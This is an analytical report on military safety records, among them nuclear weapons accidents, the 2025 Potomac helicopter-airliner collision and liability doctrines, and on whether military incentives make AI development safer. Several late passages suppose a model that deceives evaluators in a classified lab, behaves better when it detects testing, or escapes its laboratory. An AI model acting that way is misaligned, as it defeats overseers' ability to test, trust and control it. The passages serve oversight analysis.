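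Nuclear weapons accidents in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium, and the Pentagon eventually acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. By the early 1970s, Sandia's engineers had a safer design, which isolates the detonators from stray electricity and includes parts that fail safely in a fire. One of the engineers, Bob Peurifoy, spent years pressing to have it installed in older bombs. The Air Force preferred to spend money on new weapons, and bombers on alert carried some of the older bombs until 1990, as the journalist Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013).

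The United States used coded locks to prevent unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. In late 1960 members of the congressional committee on atomic energy toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. At one base they saw American bombs on planes with German pilots, and the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a rifle. Agnew and engineers at Sandia promoted a lock that would keep a bomb from working until somebody entered a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for weapons in Europe.

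Many officers resisted coded locks on nuclear weapons because a broken lock or missing code could make a weapon useless in wartime. Air Force bombers in the United States went without the locks for years, and missile submarines had no equivalent until the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later said that the Air Force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

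The pressure for both the locks and the safer bombs came from people inside the government but outside the service that would use the weapons. Laboratory engineers understood the danger and were not responsible for being ready for war at short notice. They could not give the Air Force orders, so the pace of change depended on support from above. The locks came quickly once a president took an interest, while the safer bombs had no similar support and took about twenty years.

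### Were the armed forces skilled or lucky?

No accident with a nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, examined why in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by testing two theories about organisations that handle dangerous technology.

High-reliability theory came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power stations. They found that some organisations run hazardous technology with very few accidents. In these organisations, leaders put safety first and pay for backups, front-line staff train constantly and can act on their own judgement, and everyone learns from mistakes.

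The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex, so that failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Backups may make accidents more likely by adding complexity.

Sagan expected the record of American nuclear forces to support the optimists, since the forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, but he changed his mind after studying the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The alarm went to other bases, and at one in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the signal for war instead. Pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors were heading for take-off when an officer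 drove onto the runway to stop them.

The 1968 crash in Greenland is even better evidence for Perrow's argument. The bomber was there to monitor the early-warning radar at Thule in case a Soviet attack silenced it. If one of the plane's bombs had exploded near the base, the radar and the plane would both have gone silent. That could have been mistaken for an attack, so the precaution had created a new way to start a war.

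Sagan also found that the services learned slowly from such incidents, because reporting them could damage careers and secrecy kept the details from outsiders. Military discipline made crews follow procedures, but it could also make them protect their unit. La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had set up a straw man. He said the Berkeley group had claimed only that some organisations do much better than one would expect, with great effort, not that good organisation prevents every accident.

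La Porte's modest version of the theory fits the Navy's reactors well. It also explains the weapons plants, where leaders did not meet the theory's first condition, putting safety first. Sagan is more convincing about the bombs. If Jones was right about Goldsboro, a clean record can come from luck as well as skill, and the people who keep the record cannot easily tell which produced it.

### How much of this applies to AI

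The biggest difference between nuclear technology and AI is that nuclear technology began as a state secret and reached companies later, while private firms lead in AI. In 1946, almost everyone who understood the nuclear hazards therefore worked for the programme. Today, thousands of people outside government know how to test a frontier model, so a government could staff an independent review from the start. An AI Manhattan Project would weaken this advantage if it hired most of those people and classified their work.

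Outsiders without access would have less evidence about the safety of a classified AI system than they had about nuclear sites. Scientists could find plutonium from Rocky Flats by digging up soil outside the fence, whereas a model that deceives its evaluators inside a classified laboratory leaves nothing comparable outside to measure. Late action also helps less with AI, because nobody can recall a stolen model once thieves have copied it, while DOE can still pump waste out of Hanford's tanks eighty years on.

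Rickover's methods would be hard to copy in full for AI. They relied on reactor designs that changed slowly, so crews and engineers could learn from thousands of reactor-years of operation, while AI companies release new frontier models every few months. By the time a military buys a finished model, the company has also already made the kind of design decisions that Rickover's office made for reactors. The military could still supervise its suppliers, as Rickover's engineers did when Westinghouse and General Electric built the Navy's reactors. But the Pentagon would need its own engineers who could reject a model, and a director with the time and standing to back them.

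The waste cases suggest that state pollution permits could be another source of pressure. A military data centre needs electricity and cooling water, and its generators may need such permits. These would give outsiders some leverage over the site even if every AI law exempted it. As with the drums of mixed waste, the state's authority would be partial. It could regulate the generators' exhaust but would have no authority over the AI model they power.

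## Did civilian rules reach military aircraft, medical experiments and germ laboratories?

American military aircraft must follow many civilian rules when they share the sky with airliners. One important rule exempts sensitive military missions, and the Pentagon decides which missions qualify. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter flying under that exemption collided with an airliner over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the exemption did not contribute to the collision. The first cause they named was a failure by the civilian regulator, which had authority over the airspace and had received warnings for years. The aviation record does not show whether civilian rules reached military medical experiments and germ laboratories, which fall under other laws and regulators.

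### How the military got its exemption

The rule concerns Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with ADS-B Out transmits its identity, position, altitude and speed once a second. Controllers on the ground pick up the signal, and so can any pilot with the matching receiver, ADS-B In. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control, made ADS-B Out compulsory in busy airspace from January 1, 2020, but did not require ADS-B In.

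According to the FAA's *Revision to Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Equipment and Use Requirements* (2019), the Pentagon raised security concerns when the agency proposed the ADS-B Out mandate in 2007. The final rule of 2010 nevertheless made no exception for national security. It required any aircraft with the equipment to transmit at all times, because the FAA thought it impractical to set different standards for different kinds of flight.

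Over the next few years, private flight tracking improved so much that anyone with an inexpensive receiver could follow an aircraft on a map in real time, including aircraft used to watch drug smugglers or carry senior officials. In the defence act for fiscal 2019, Congress stopped the Transportation Department from enforcing the mandate on fighters, bombers and special-mission aircraft, as Aviation Week's *Is The U.S. Military Prepared For ADS-B Out Implementation?* reports. In July 2019 the FAA added its own exemption, which took effect immediately, without the usual prior public consultation, because the FAA feared that a delay would draw attention to the weakness.

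The FAA (2024) regulations set two conditions for flying without transmitting. The aircraft must be on a "sensitive government mission" for defence, homeland security, intelligence or law enforcement, and transmitting must either compromise the mission's security or put people or property at risk. The agency flying the mission judges whether the mission meets these conditions. The FAA checks that controllers can safely handle an aircraft that isn't transmitting, but it "will not make an independent assessment" of national security.

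The FAA also approves broad categories of mission in agreement with the Pentagon as a whole, and does not review individual flights. In 2019 it expected agencies not to use the exemption routinely, but officials who never see individual requests would find it hard to tell whether use had become routine.

An AI law could have the same weakness. If it exempted sensitive defence models and let the defence ministry decide which models were sensitive, the regulator would have to rely on the ministry's judgment of how many models needed the exemption.

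### A routine flight on a sensitive route

The Black Hawk helicopter had a crew of three, and its pilot was taking an annual test with night-vision goggles. The aviation news service AIN (2025) described the flight as a routine check ride. The helicopter left Fort Belvoir in Virginia, landed at sites in Virginia and Maryland, and then followed the Potomac south towards Reagan National Airport. In March 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Hegseth questioning the Pentagon's use of the exemption around Washington.

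The Pentagon counted this test of one pilot's flying as exempt because it considered the helicopter's routes and landing sites sensitive. Jennifer Homendy explained this to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). She chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents. An adversary might have learned very little from watching the flight, but the FAA had agreed to leave that judgement to the Pentagon.

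The crew may not have wanted the exemption. About eight minutes before the collision, the helicopter's transponder, the radio that identifies an aircraft to controllers, switched to a mode that should have started the broadcast. Investigators think the crew probably switched modes to make themselves visible before reaching the crowded airspace. The Army had instructed crews not to change modes in flight because it believed this kept them looking down for too long, although the change took two button presses.

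The helicopter still did not broadcast. Its transponder's broadcast function was switched off and the unit had the wrong time source. Investigators found no record of any broadcast since the Army installed the unit in April 2023. A check the Army required after installation should have caught the fault. Several other helicopters in the battalion also had the wrong time source, and the Army had no regular inspection that would have revealed it.

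The exemption may have helped to hide this fault. An airliner that stayed silent for 21 months would have broken the rule on every flight through busy airspace, and somebody would probably have asked why. Silence from an Army helicopter near Washington was much less surprising. Similarly, if a defence laboratory did not have to report AI incidents, outsiders might not know whether a lack of reports meant that none had happened.

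### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* names the FAA first in its statement of probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of collision.

On the stretch of the route beside the airport, helicopters were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. A helicopter at 200 feet over the river's eastern bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner landing on runway 33. The FAA had not designed the route to keep the two apart, but it did not warn pilots of this on its charts. Three pilots from the Army battalion told investigators they had assumed that staying below the published altitude kept them clear of airliners.

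The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The board blamed the Army for the helicopter's height because the Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be while still working within design limits.

Controllers handled more traffic by relying on pilots to avoid each other by sight. That night one controller was responsible for both airliners and helicopters, and had 12 aircraft to handle about 90 seconds before the collision. The helicopter crew twice reported that they could see the airliner and offered to keep clear of it. About 17 seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind it, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the key words. The airliner's pilots were busy with a difficult turn towards the runway and seem to have noticed the helicopter about one second before impact.

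The board did not list the missing broadcast among the causes or contributing factors. Radar was already tracking the helicopter, so a broadcast would hardly have changed when the controller's collision alarm sounded. The airliner had no ADS-B In, so its pilots could not have received the signal.

This finding depends on the airliner's equipment. The safety board simulated the same approach with a receiver that gave spoken warnings, and the first one gave the helicopter's direction and distance 59 seconds before the collision. The airliner's actual system gave the warning "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. Homendy has said that receivers on both aircraft would have prevented it, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

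These receivers work best when every aircraft nearby is broadcasting. The exemption did little harm in January 2025 partly because civilian rules did not require airliners to carry receivers. It would matter more if they did, just as a defence exemption in an AI law matters more when the law is strong.

### The warnings that each side had

The FAA had relevant data. Its radar records, which the board examined after the crash, showed 348 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when a helicopter on one of two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of an airplane. An automated system flagged 874 possible safety problems in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. The FAA's reviewers, who mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near collision, although pilots and controllers reported several near collisions in that period.

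Some FAA staff had identified the danger. In 2013 a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area, and a group of controllers from the airport's tower proposed moving or closing that part of the route. They repeated the proposal in later years and recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors had not adopted it. They also asked for the helicopter chart to mark known "hotspots" with warnings, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

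The Army knew less because it had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data and did not take part in the national system through which airlines and the FAA share safety data. The brigade's safety manager had no reports on file of near collisions around the airport. The Army was therefore unaware that its crews routinely flew above the route's altitude limit. These gaps also broke the Pentagon's own safety management rules, which nobody had enforced well enough to close them.

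Part of the problem was that civilian and military operators did not share warnings. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system reacts to a helicopter without one, the helicopter's pilot may never find out. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off these alarms. An Army representative said at the board's hearing that the Army would have found such information valuable too.

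The case is therefore poor evidence that military programmes are dangerous mainly because civilian regulators lack authority over them. The FAA had authority over this route throughout, whereas outsiders had none over the nuclear weapons plants for decades. The FAA also ran the control tower, so on the civilian side, too, the same organisation was under pressure to keep traffic moving and responsible for safety. It had set up a separate office in 2004 to oversee its controllers independently, but this did not prevent the accident.

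The civilian agency, the FAA, was not especially open either. Some of its air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final. Homendy told Congress that the FAA had repeatedly failed to hand over information the board requested, sometimes after agreeing to provide it.

### Who could have stopped the flights

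The FAA could have closed the route at any time, but it acted only after the accident, which killed 67 people. It restricted the airspace immediately afterward, and on March 14, 2025, three days after an urgent recommendation from the safety board, it removed the dangerous section from its charts. It also barred airplanes from using certain runways during a limited set of helicopter operations nearby. The board judged that these steps went further than it had asked. The FAA's actions show that a civilian agency can change where the Army flies, even over the capital.

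Civilian controllers also direct military pilots during flight. The Army crew needed the tower's clearance to fly through the area, and the battalion had agreed in writing to keep to the route's altitudes. The exemption removed one source of information about the helicopter, but the crew still had to follow the controller's instructions.

The safety board can investigate more than the FAA can after an accident, but it cannot order anyone to make changes. Its investigators examined the Army's helicopter, interviewed Army pilots and questioned officials at a public hearing. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports 50 recommendations, including 33 to the FAA, eight to the Army and five to the Pentagon's policy board on aviation.

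Recipients can ignore these recommendations. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the safety board asked the FAA to require ADS-B equipment, including receivers, for air tours in busy areas. In November 2024, two months before the Potomac collision, the FAA replied that the existing requirements were adequate. By the time of the final report, the Army had not yet set up regular transponder inspections or described the altimeter problem in its Black Hawk manuals.

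The board also had access to the Army because an airliner was involved. Congress gave it a mandate to investigate civil aviation accidents, which would not clearly have covered a collision between two Army helicopters over a firing range. An investigator with similar powers over AI could examine a military model that had harmed civilians, but might never learn of an accident that affected only the laboratory where it happened.

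### What Congress has changed

Congress first responded with the defence act for fiscal 2026. The aviation magazine FLYING reported that the bill would generally require military training flights within 30 miles of Washington to broadcast their position. However, the secretaries of defence and transportation could waive this for national security, or if they judged that commercial flights were not at risk. The safety board strongly opposed these provisions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the act widened the military's exemptions. Both accounts could be right, since a new requirement with generous waivers can be easier to avoid than the existing rule.

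The Senate then passed the ROTOR Act, which focused on ADS-B and would have repealed that part of the defence act. The House passed a broader bill, the ALERT Act, which its sponsors said dealt with all 50 of the board's recommendations. AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* reports that the House bill also banned using ADS-B data for anything except safety and efficient air traffic, to make private pilots more willing to install the equipment. This ban would do little for the military, which worries mainly about people who would ignore it.

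Negotiators found the military provisions harder to settle than the civilian ones. On November 17, 2026, Cantwell and the Republican senator Ted Cruz announced a deal to put receivers in airliners and other civilian aircraft, but the terms for the armed forces remained open. Cantwell demanded that military aircraft meet "the same standards as everyone else" (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*). An agreement on the armed forces followed on December 7, involving the armed services committees of both chambers and the committees that deal with transport.

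Under the final text, routine flights, training flights to maintain pilots' skills, and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer count as sensitive, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The FAA would have a year to rewrite its regulations and agreements to match and have to review the exceptions every year. The Transportation Department's inspector general would audit the FAA's oversight, and each agency that used an exception would face a yearly compliance review. This account comes from Cantwell's side, which accuses the military of having "exploited" the exemption.

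Secret missions would keep their exemption, which is reasonable because a broadcast could get a crew killed. More importantly, Congress would decide that some kinds of flight can never be sensitive, even if the Pentagon disagrees. The new text would probably have required the Black Hawk to broadcast on its test flight, but its faulty transponder would still have prevented it from doing so unless an inspection had found the fault first.

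Congress had not yet voted when the negotiators announced the agreement. ABC News reported that leaders expected to attach it to a larger year-end package, possibly the government funding bill. If it passes, the military exemption will narrow almost two years after the accident, following a long campaign by the victims' families.

One collision cannot show how often military exemptions cause harm. The Potomac collision is well documented because it was the deadliest American air crash since 2001. Investigators study accidents, so flights that used the exemption safely leave no comparable record. The agreement would also require GAO to compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change, which would give outsiders the count of exempt flights they need to calculate a rate.

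## Do military incentives make AI development less safe or safer?

An exemption from safety law does the most harm when the people it covers would take too little care without the law. Armed forces have good reasons to be careful, because a weapon they cannot control can kill their own side, and strong reasons to hurry, because a rival may gain the capability first. These incentives probably favour AI that works reliably in tasks an army can rehearse, but they do much less to prevent loss of control of a general-purpose model. Almost all the evidence comes from AI in use, and very little from the laboratories that develop it.

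### Sullivan's "abnormal" technology

Sullivan, who teaches law at the US military academy at West Point and writes in a personal capacity, calls military AI an "abnormal" technology. Sullivan is responding to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, partly because organisations are cautious where mistakes have serious consequences. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, so Sullivan mostly fills a gap they had acknowledged.

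Sullivan argues that armies lack three of the restraints on civilian adoption, one of which is the freedom to wait. Small advantages matter in war, and commanders cannot be sure how far ahead the enemy is, so they plan for the worst and treat delay as the bigger danger. Sullivan's best evidence is the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which states that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". "Alignment" could mean that an AI shares its operators' aims or only that Pentagon offices agree with each other, and the first meaning would make the statement much more alarming. The strategy is clearer that exercises making no meaningful use of AI face a funding review, so a unit that tried a tool, found it unsafe and left it out could put its funding at risk.

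Another restraint is having to bear the consequences of one's own mistakes, but taxpayers cover the cost of failed weapons, and civilians near the fighting suffer the effects of some that work. Sullivan says that the AI tools Lavender and Habsora helped Israel's armed forces go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The law of war prohibits strikes expected to cause excessive civilian harm, but sets no limit on the total harm from all strikes. If two civilian deaths are proportionate in every strike, a thousand strikes may lawfully kill 2,000 civilians. In Ukraine, a government-backed programme lets foreign arms companies test products at the front, where Ukrainians suffer if the products fail.

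These examples vary in strength. Sullivan also cites the Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies at once as a sign that it can afford waste, but a prudent buyer might do the same to avoid depending on one supplier. Ukrainian soldiers also die when good weapons arrive late, so many might accept the risk of a prototype. Gaza is the strongest case because the civilians had no say and nothing to gain.

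The last restraint missing from military AI is outside scrutiny. When a chatbot invents a legal precedent, the judge notices. After an air strike, the people who know what the software recommended work for the armed forces, and they often cannot establish who was in the building. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Their research also shows that an army can study its own errors when it wants to.

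Sullivan compares armies with hospitals and other businesses that buy AI. For a military laboratory training a frontier model, an AI company is a fairer comparison because it is also in a race. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list steamboats, mining and meatpacking among the industries that neglected safety while other people suffered the harm. Regulation ended those races by making companies pay for that harm. Outsiders have fewer ways to make a defence programme pay, especially in court.

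### Who can sue

Since 1946 the Federal Tort Claims Act has let people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, much as they would sue a company. The act excludes claims arising from wartime combat and from "discretionary" decisions, which are official judgements about policy. The Supreme Court has further restricted such suits.

The broadest bar on suing the government applies to service members, who under *Feres v. United States* (1950) cannot sue for injuries "incident to" their service. Lower courts have interpreted this rule very broadly. In April 2021, a government employee distracted by her phone turned a van into the path of Air Force Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck, killing him as he rode his motorcycle home for lunch. Judges dismissed his widow's suit, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in *Beck v. United States* (2025). Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed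 with critics that *Feres* was hard to justify but wanted Congress to fix it. In 2019 Congress had created a payment scheme, but only for some medical malpractice.

The government mainly defends *Feres* by arguing that lawsuits would draw judges into military discipline. *The Feres Doctrine* (2026), by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against the rule, puts the number of people it affects at about 1.33 million on active duty and 770,000 in the National Guard and reserves. A soldier run over by an AI-guided vehicle in training would probably have no claim against the government.

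The soldier could try suing the manufacturer, but contractors have their own defence. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia. Its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact and then drowned. His father sued the maker, Sikorsky, because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded $725,000. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices held that state law cannot make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

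1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that military design involves a "trade-off between greater safety and greater combat effectiveness", which juries should not second-guess. The court sent the case back to decide whether Sikorsky met the conditions.

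The *Boyle* defence would probably treat a custom AI model differently from a stock one. Scalia gave the example of an officer who orders helicopters by model number. The government has not chosen how their hatches open, so the maker stays liable. A company that sells the Pentagon the same model it sells to everyone else would be in a similar position. A contractor that trained a model to the Pentagon's design might escape liability, although it is hard to write precise specifications for behaviour that emerges from training. The defence's warning requirement gives contractors a reason to disclose the dangers they find, but no reason to look for more. Justice William Brennan complained in dissent that the defence would cover even a blatant defect if the contractor had not noticed it.

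The court limited this protection in April 2026. Winston Hencely, a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at a base in Afghanistan, had sued the contractor Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber, who was its employee. The justices revived the suit by six votes to three because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the poor supervision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). By the same logic, a contractor that ignored the Pentagon's instructions for containing a model could be sued. Congress could reverse the ruling, and it has already barred suits against contractors over atomic weapons tests.

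A plaintiff with a good claim may be unable to prove it if the government withholds evidence. In October 1948 a B-29 bomber exploded over Waycross, Georgia, and three widows sued for negligence. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court upheld the refusal, establishing the modern state secrets privilege. The widows settled for a total of $170,000. When the Air Force declassified its crash reports in 1996, they revealed little about the plane's mission, according to the ABA Journal's *A state secrets doctrine is born on March 9, 1953*. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher thinks the facts of the case show how unwise the ruling was.

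*Reynolds* lets the government withhold particular evidence. Under an older line of cases, which the Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege* traces to 1876, courts dismiss the whole suit if its subject is secret. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that judges cannot treat classified information as public just because it seems to have leaked, if the government has never confirmed it. A newspaper's account of a model escaping from a secret laboratory might therefore be useless in court.

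If the escaped model harmed a civilian, the government would surely also argue that how it trained the model was a discretionary decision, as *Boyle* treats the choice of a military design. These barriers to a lawsuit remove most of the threat of damages for a defence programme. They matter less for the worst accidents, because no AI company could pay for a catastrophe either.

### How much risk is acceptable

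Safety engineers try to set an acceptable level of risk before anyone is hurt. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, argues that talk of an arms race with China is raising that level for military AI.

Their model of good practice is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed ways to analyse the risks of nuclear power. Starr separated what engineers can calculate, such as how often a reactor will fail and how many people will die, from society's decision about how many deaths the benefits justify. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target far below it. That limit was lenient, since it would permit roughly 34,000 deaths a year in the United States today. But even during an arms race, Starr stated a number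 that people could debate and engineers could test a design against.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of promising that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the phrase or giving a probability. They say armed forces then borrow the companies' methods. The Pentagon's own safety standard, MIL-STD-882, calls for eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the rest. Yet Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate generative AI, tested for general capabilities instead. It ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

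The paper has less evidence that arms-race thinking caused this. It quotes Vice President JD Vance dismissing "hand-wringing about safety" and cites articles by technology executives about staying ahead of China. These are opinions, and they don't show how any Pentagon official decided how much risk was acceptable. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that military spending on AI was far too small at the time to count as an arms race. Officials who believe there is a race may still cut corners on safety, even if there isn't one.

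If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, the armed forces had better standards than civilian companies and weakened them by copying those companies. This is almost the reverse of the usual worry about military origins, and it suggests that a defence laboratory that kept its traditional methods could be safer than a company.

Those methods would probably not be enough for a frontier model. A traditional safety case argues that one system is safe for one job in one setting, but a general-purpose model can do many jobs in many settings. Khlaaf and Myers West would assess each use separately. This makes sense for a model that translates intercepted calls, but it doesn't cover the months of training before the model has any use. They also consider much of the concern about models undermining their makers' control speculative, so their approach gives it little attention.

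### Brittle models and trusting officers

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, Harvard researchers and a strategist at the US Army War College, focus on AI that helps decide when to use lethal force. They worry mainly about brittleness, a sharp fall in performance when conditions differ from those in training, sometimes in ways a person would consider trivial. Testing can make this worse. Suppose a targeting model learns from images of many landscapes, but the army tests it only in temperate Europe and engineers keep adjusting it until it passes. It may then do badly in the tropics even though its training data included jungle.

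The people using a model may not notice its errors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that a targeting algorithm in a new environment can be both wrong and confident, and that enemies will try to cause such errors by tampering with its data. Human supervision is a limited safeguard because, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), people over-rely on automated systems even when other information contradicts them.

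Better models may be less brittle, but each new version needs to be retested. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not specify how large an update must be to require revalidation, or how often to re-examine a model that keeps learning. They also warn that the rush to put general-purpose models into military service encourages premature deployment, particularly in classified settings. They give no example of this, and their proposed rules would not cover a laboratory model that only writes code.

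### Danzig's roulette

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, made a broader argument in *Technology Roulette*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS in 2018, before the current generation of AI existed. He accepted that the United States had good reasons to seek superior technology but denied that superiority would make it secure. Deterrence discourages attacks but does nothing to prevent the accidents that complex, opaque new technology will produce. Rivals soon copy the technology, often with lower safety standards, and the effects of their mistakes can spread across borders. Danzig predicted that the American security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" on several occasions.

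Danzig concluded that engineers should plan for failure during design, because regaining control after an organisation has come to depend on a technology is very expensive and may be impossible. He put little faith in a human "in the loop". As Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018) explains, an officer who sees the battle only through a computer's display is a poor check on that computer.

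In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig complained that the Pentagon was too slow to act on AI and needed "to get out of bed". This is compatible with his earlier view, since an organisation can be slow to adopt a technology and then use it carelessly.

### Reliability and control

Danzig's "loss of control" includes ordinary accidents and sabotage. When judging military incentives, it helps to separate unreliability, where a system fails at a task it was built for, from loss of control in a narrower sense, where a system acts against its operators' intentions.

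Testers can measure reliability. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, they can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Industrial engineers grade safety functions by "safety integrity level", and the highest level allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that by testing alone takes about 30,000 consecutive tests without a failure. An army with a large budget and a good simulator could run that many.

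The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. The first assumption is less reliable in war, because the enemy tries to create conditions that nobody has tested. The second is false for a general-purpose model that can detect a test and behaves better during it. In that case another 30,000 passes would add very little, since they would only confirm that the model behaves well during tests.

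Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers already test for, and they expect any system to work reliably in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. That gradual path is a real safeguard in civilian life, but an army gives it up when it fields a model early because of a war.

### The case for military control

The best reason to expect military incentives to make AI safer is that commanders need weapons they can control. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet as hostile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The US Army then ordered its Patriot batteries out of automatic mode. A weapon that doesn't follow instructions may kill the soldiers beside it, which gives an army a stronger motive to prevent such failures than an AI company that may lose a customer when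 its chatbot ignores an instruction.

The military's motive to keep its systems under control did not prevent a fatal accident in Iraq, where one unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and a US Navy pilot died. Commanders also need obedience most on the battlefield, long after the laboratory has made the choices that determine whether a model can be controlled. They can require a model to follow orders in trials, but a deceptive model would do so too.

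Armed forces also test and train far more than most software companies. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to chat for so long. A military service that rehearses for years and drills its crews would be more likely to catch such a mistake. But Danzig pointed out that civilian developers also have an advantage, because they can test a self-driving car on the roads it will use, whereas no military exercise fully reproduces a real enemy.

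The argument that military incentives make AI development safer is most convincing on security. A classified site has guards, vetted staff and networks cut off from the internet, which make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to steal a model's weights. Isolating the networks also helps against loss of control, because it makes it harder for a model to reach outside computers.

Secret programmes do leak, however. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that almost certainly came from the National Security Agency, and within weeks the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. If a company made the model, guarding the military's copy does not protect the copies on the company's own servers. Khlaaf and Myers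 West add that when military and commercial models are not kept apart, an attacker can compromise the military models through the commercial models' suppliers.

The remaining argument is that a state project has no customers to win and no investors demanding a release, so it could delay a model for six months without losing sales. This is a serious advantage over a company in a crowded market. Yet customers and regulators sometimes reward caution. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the self-driving car company Waymo, which expanded conservatively, outlasted the more aggressive Cruise, whose licence regulators had revoked. They concede that social media companies were not rewarded for caution in this way, because it was so hard to trace harm to a particular product.

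A state project would still race against other states. A company can try its competitors' products once they are on sale, but a secret programme's rival is usually another secret programme, so its leaders can always suspect that they are behind, and nobody can easily prove them wrong. The freedom to delay is most useful to a government that is confident of its lead or can check what the other side is doing.

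### Evidence from development

Very little of this evidence is about how AI is developed. The cases from Gaza, Ukraine and the Patriot shootdowns concern systems already in use. No public study compares how often models from military and civilian laboratories deceive evaluators or evade control. Such a comparison may not yet be possible, because no military laboratory is known to train frontier models.

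Military software offers the closest substitute for direct evidence about military AI. On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew. *Machine Failing* (2024) reports that later investigations also found problems with the ship's navigation software, and it traces such accidents to how the armed forces buy and develop software. In its own review, the Navy criticised designers for adding automation without considering sailors who had trained on older equipment. The Navy has an excellent record on reactors, so this failure in software development suggests that a careful culture in one branch of engineering does not automatically spread to another. However, it was a failure of reliability in a system with a known task.

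An older case is a closer example of scientists being surprised by what they built. In 1954, American weapons scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. They were among the best in the world and had strong reasons to predict the yield correctly. They expected about six megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in the bomb would react. The fallout contaminated more than 600 people.

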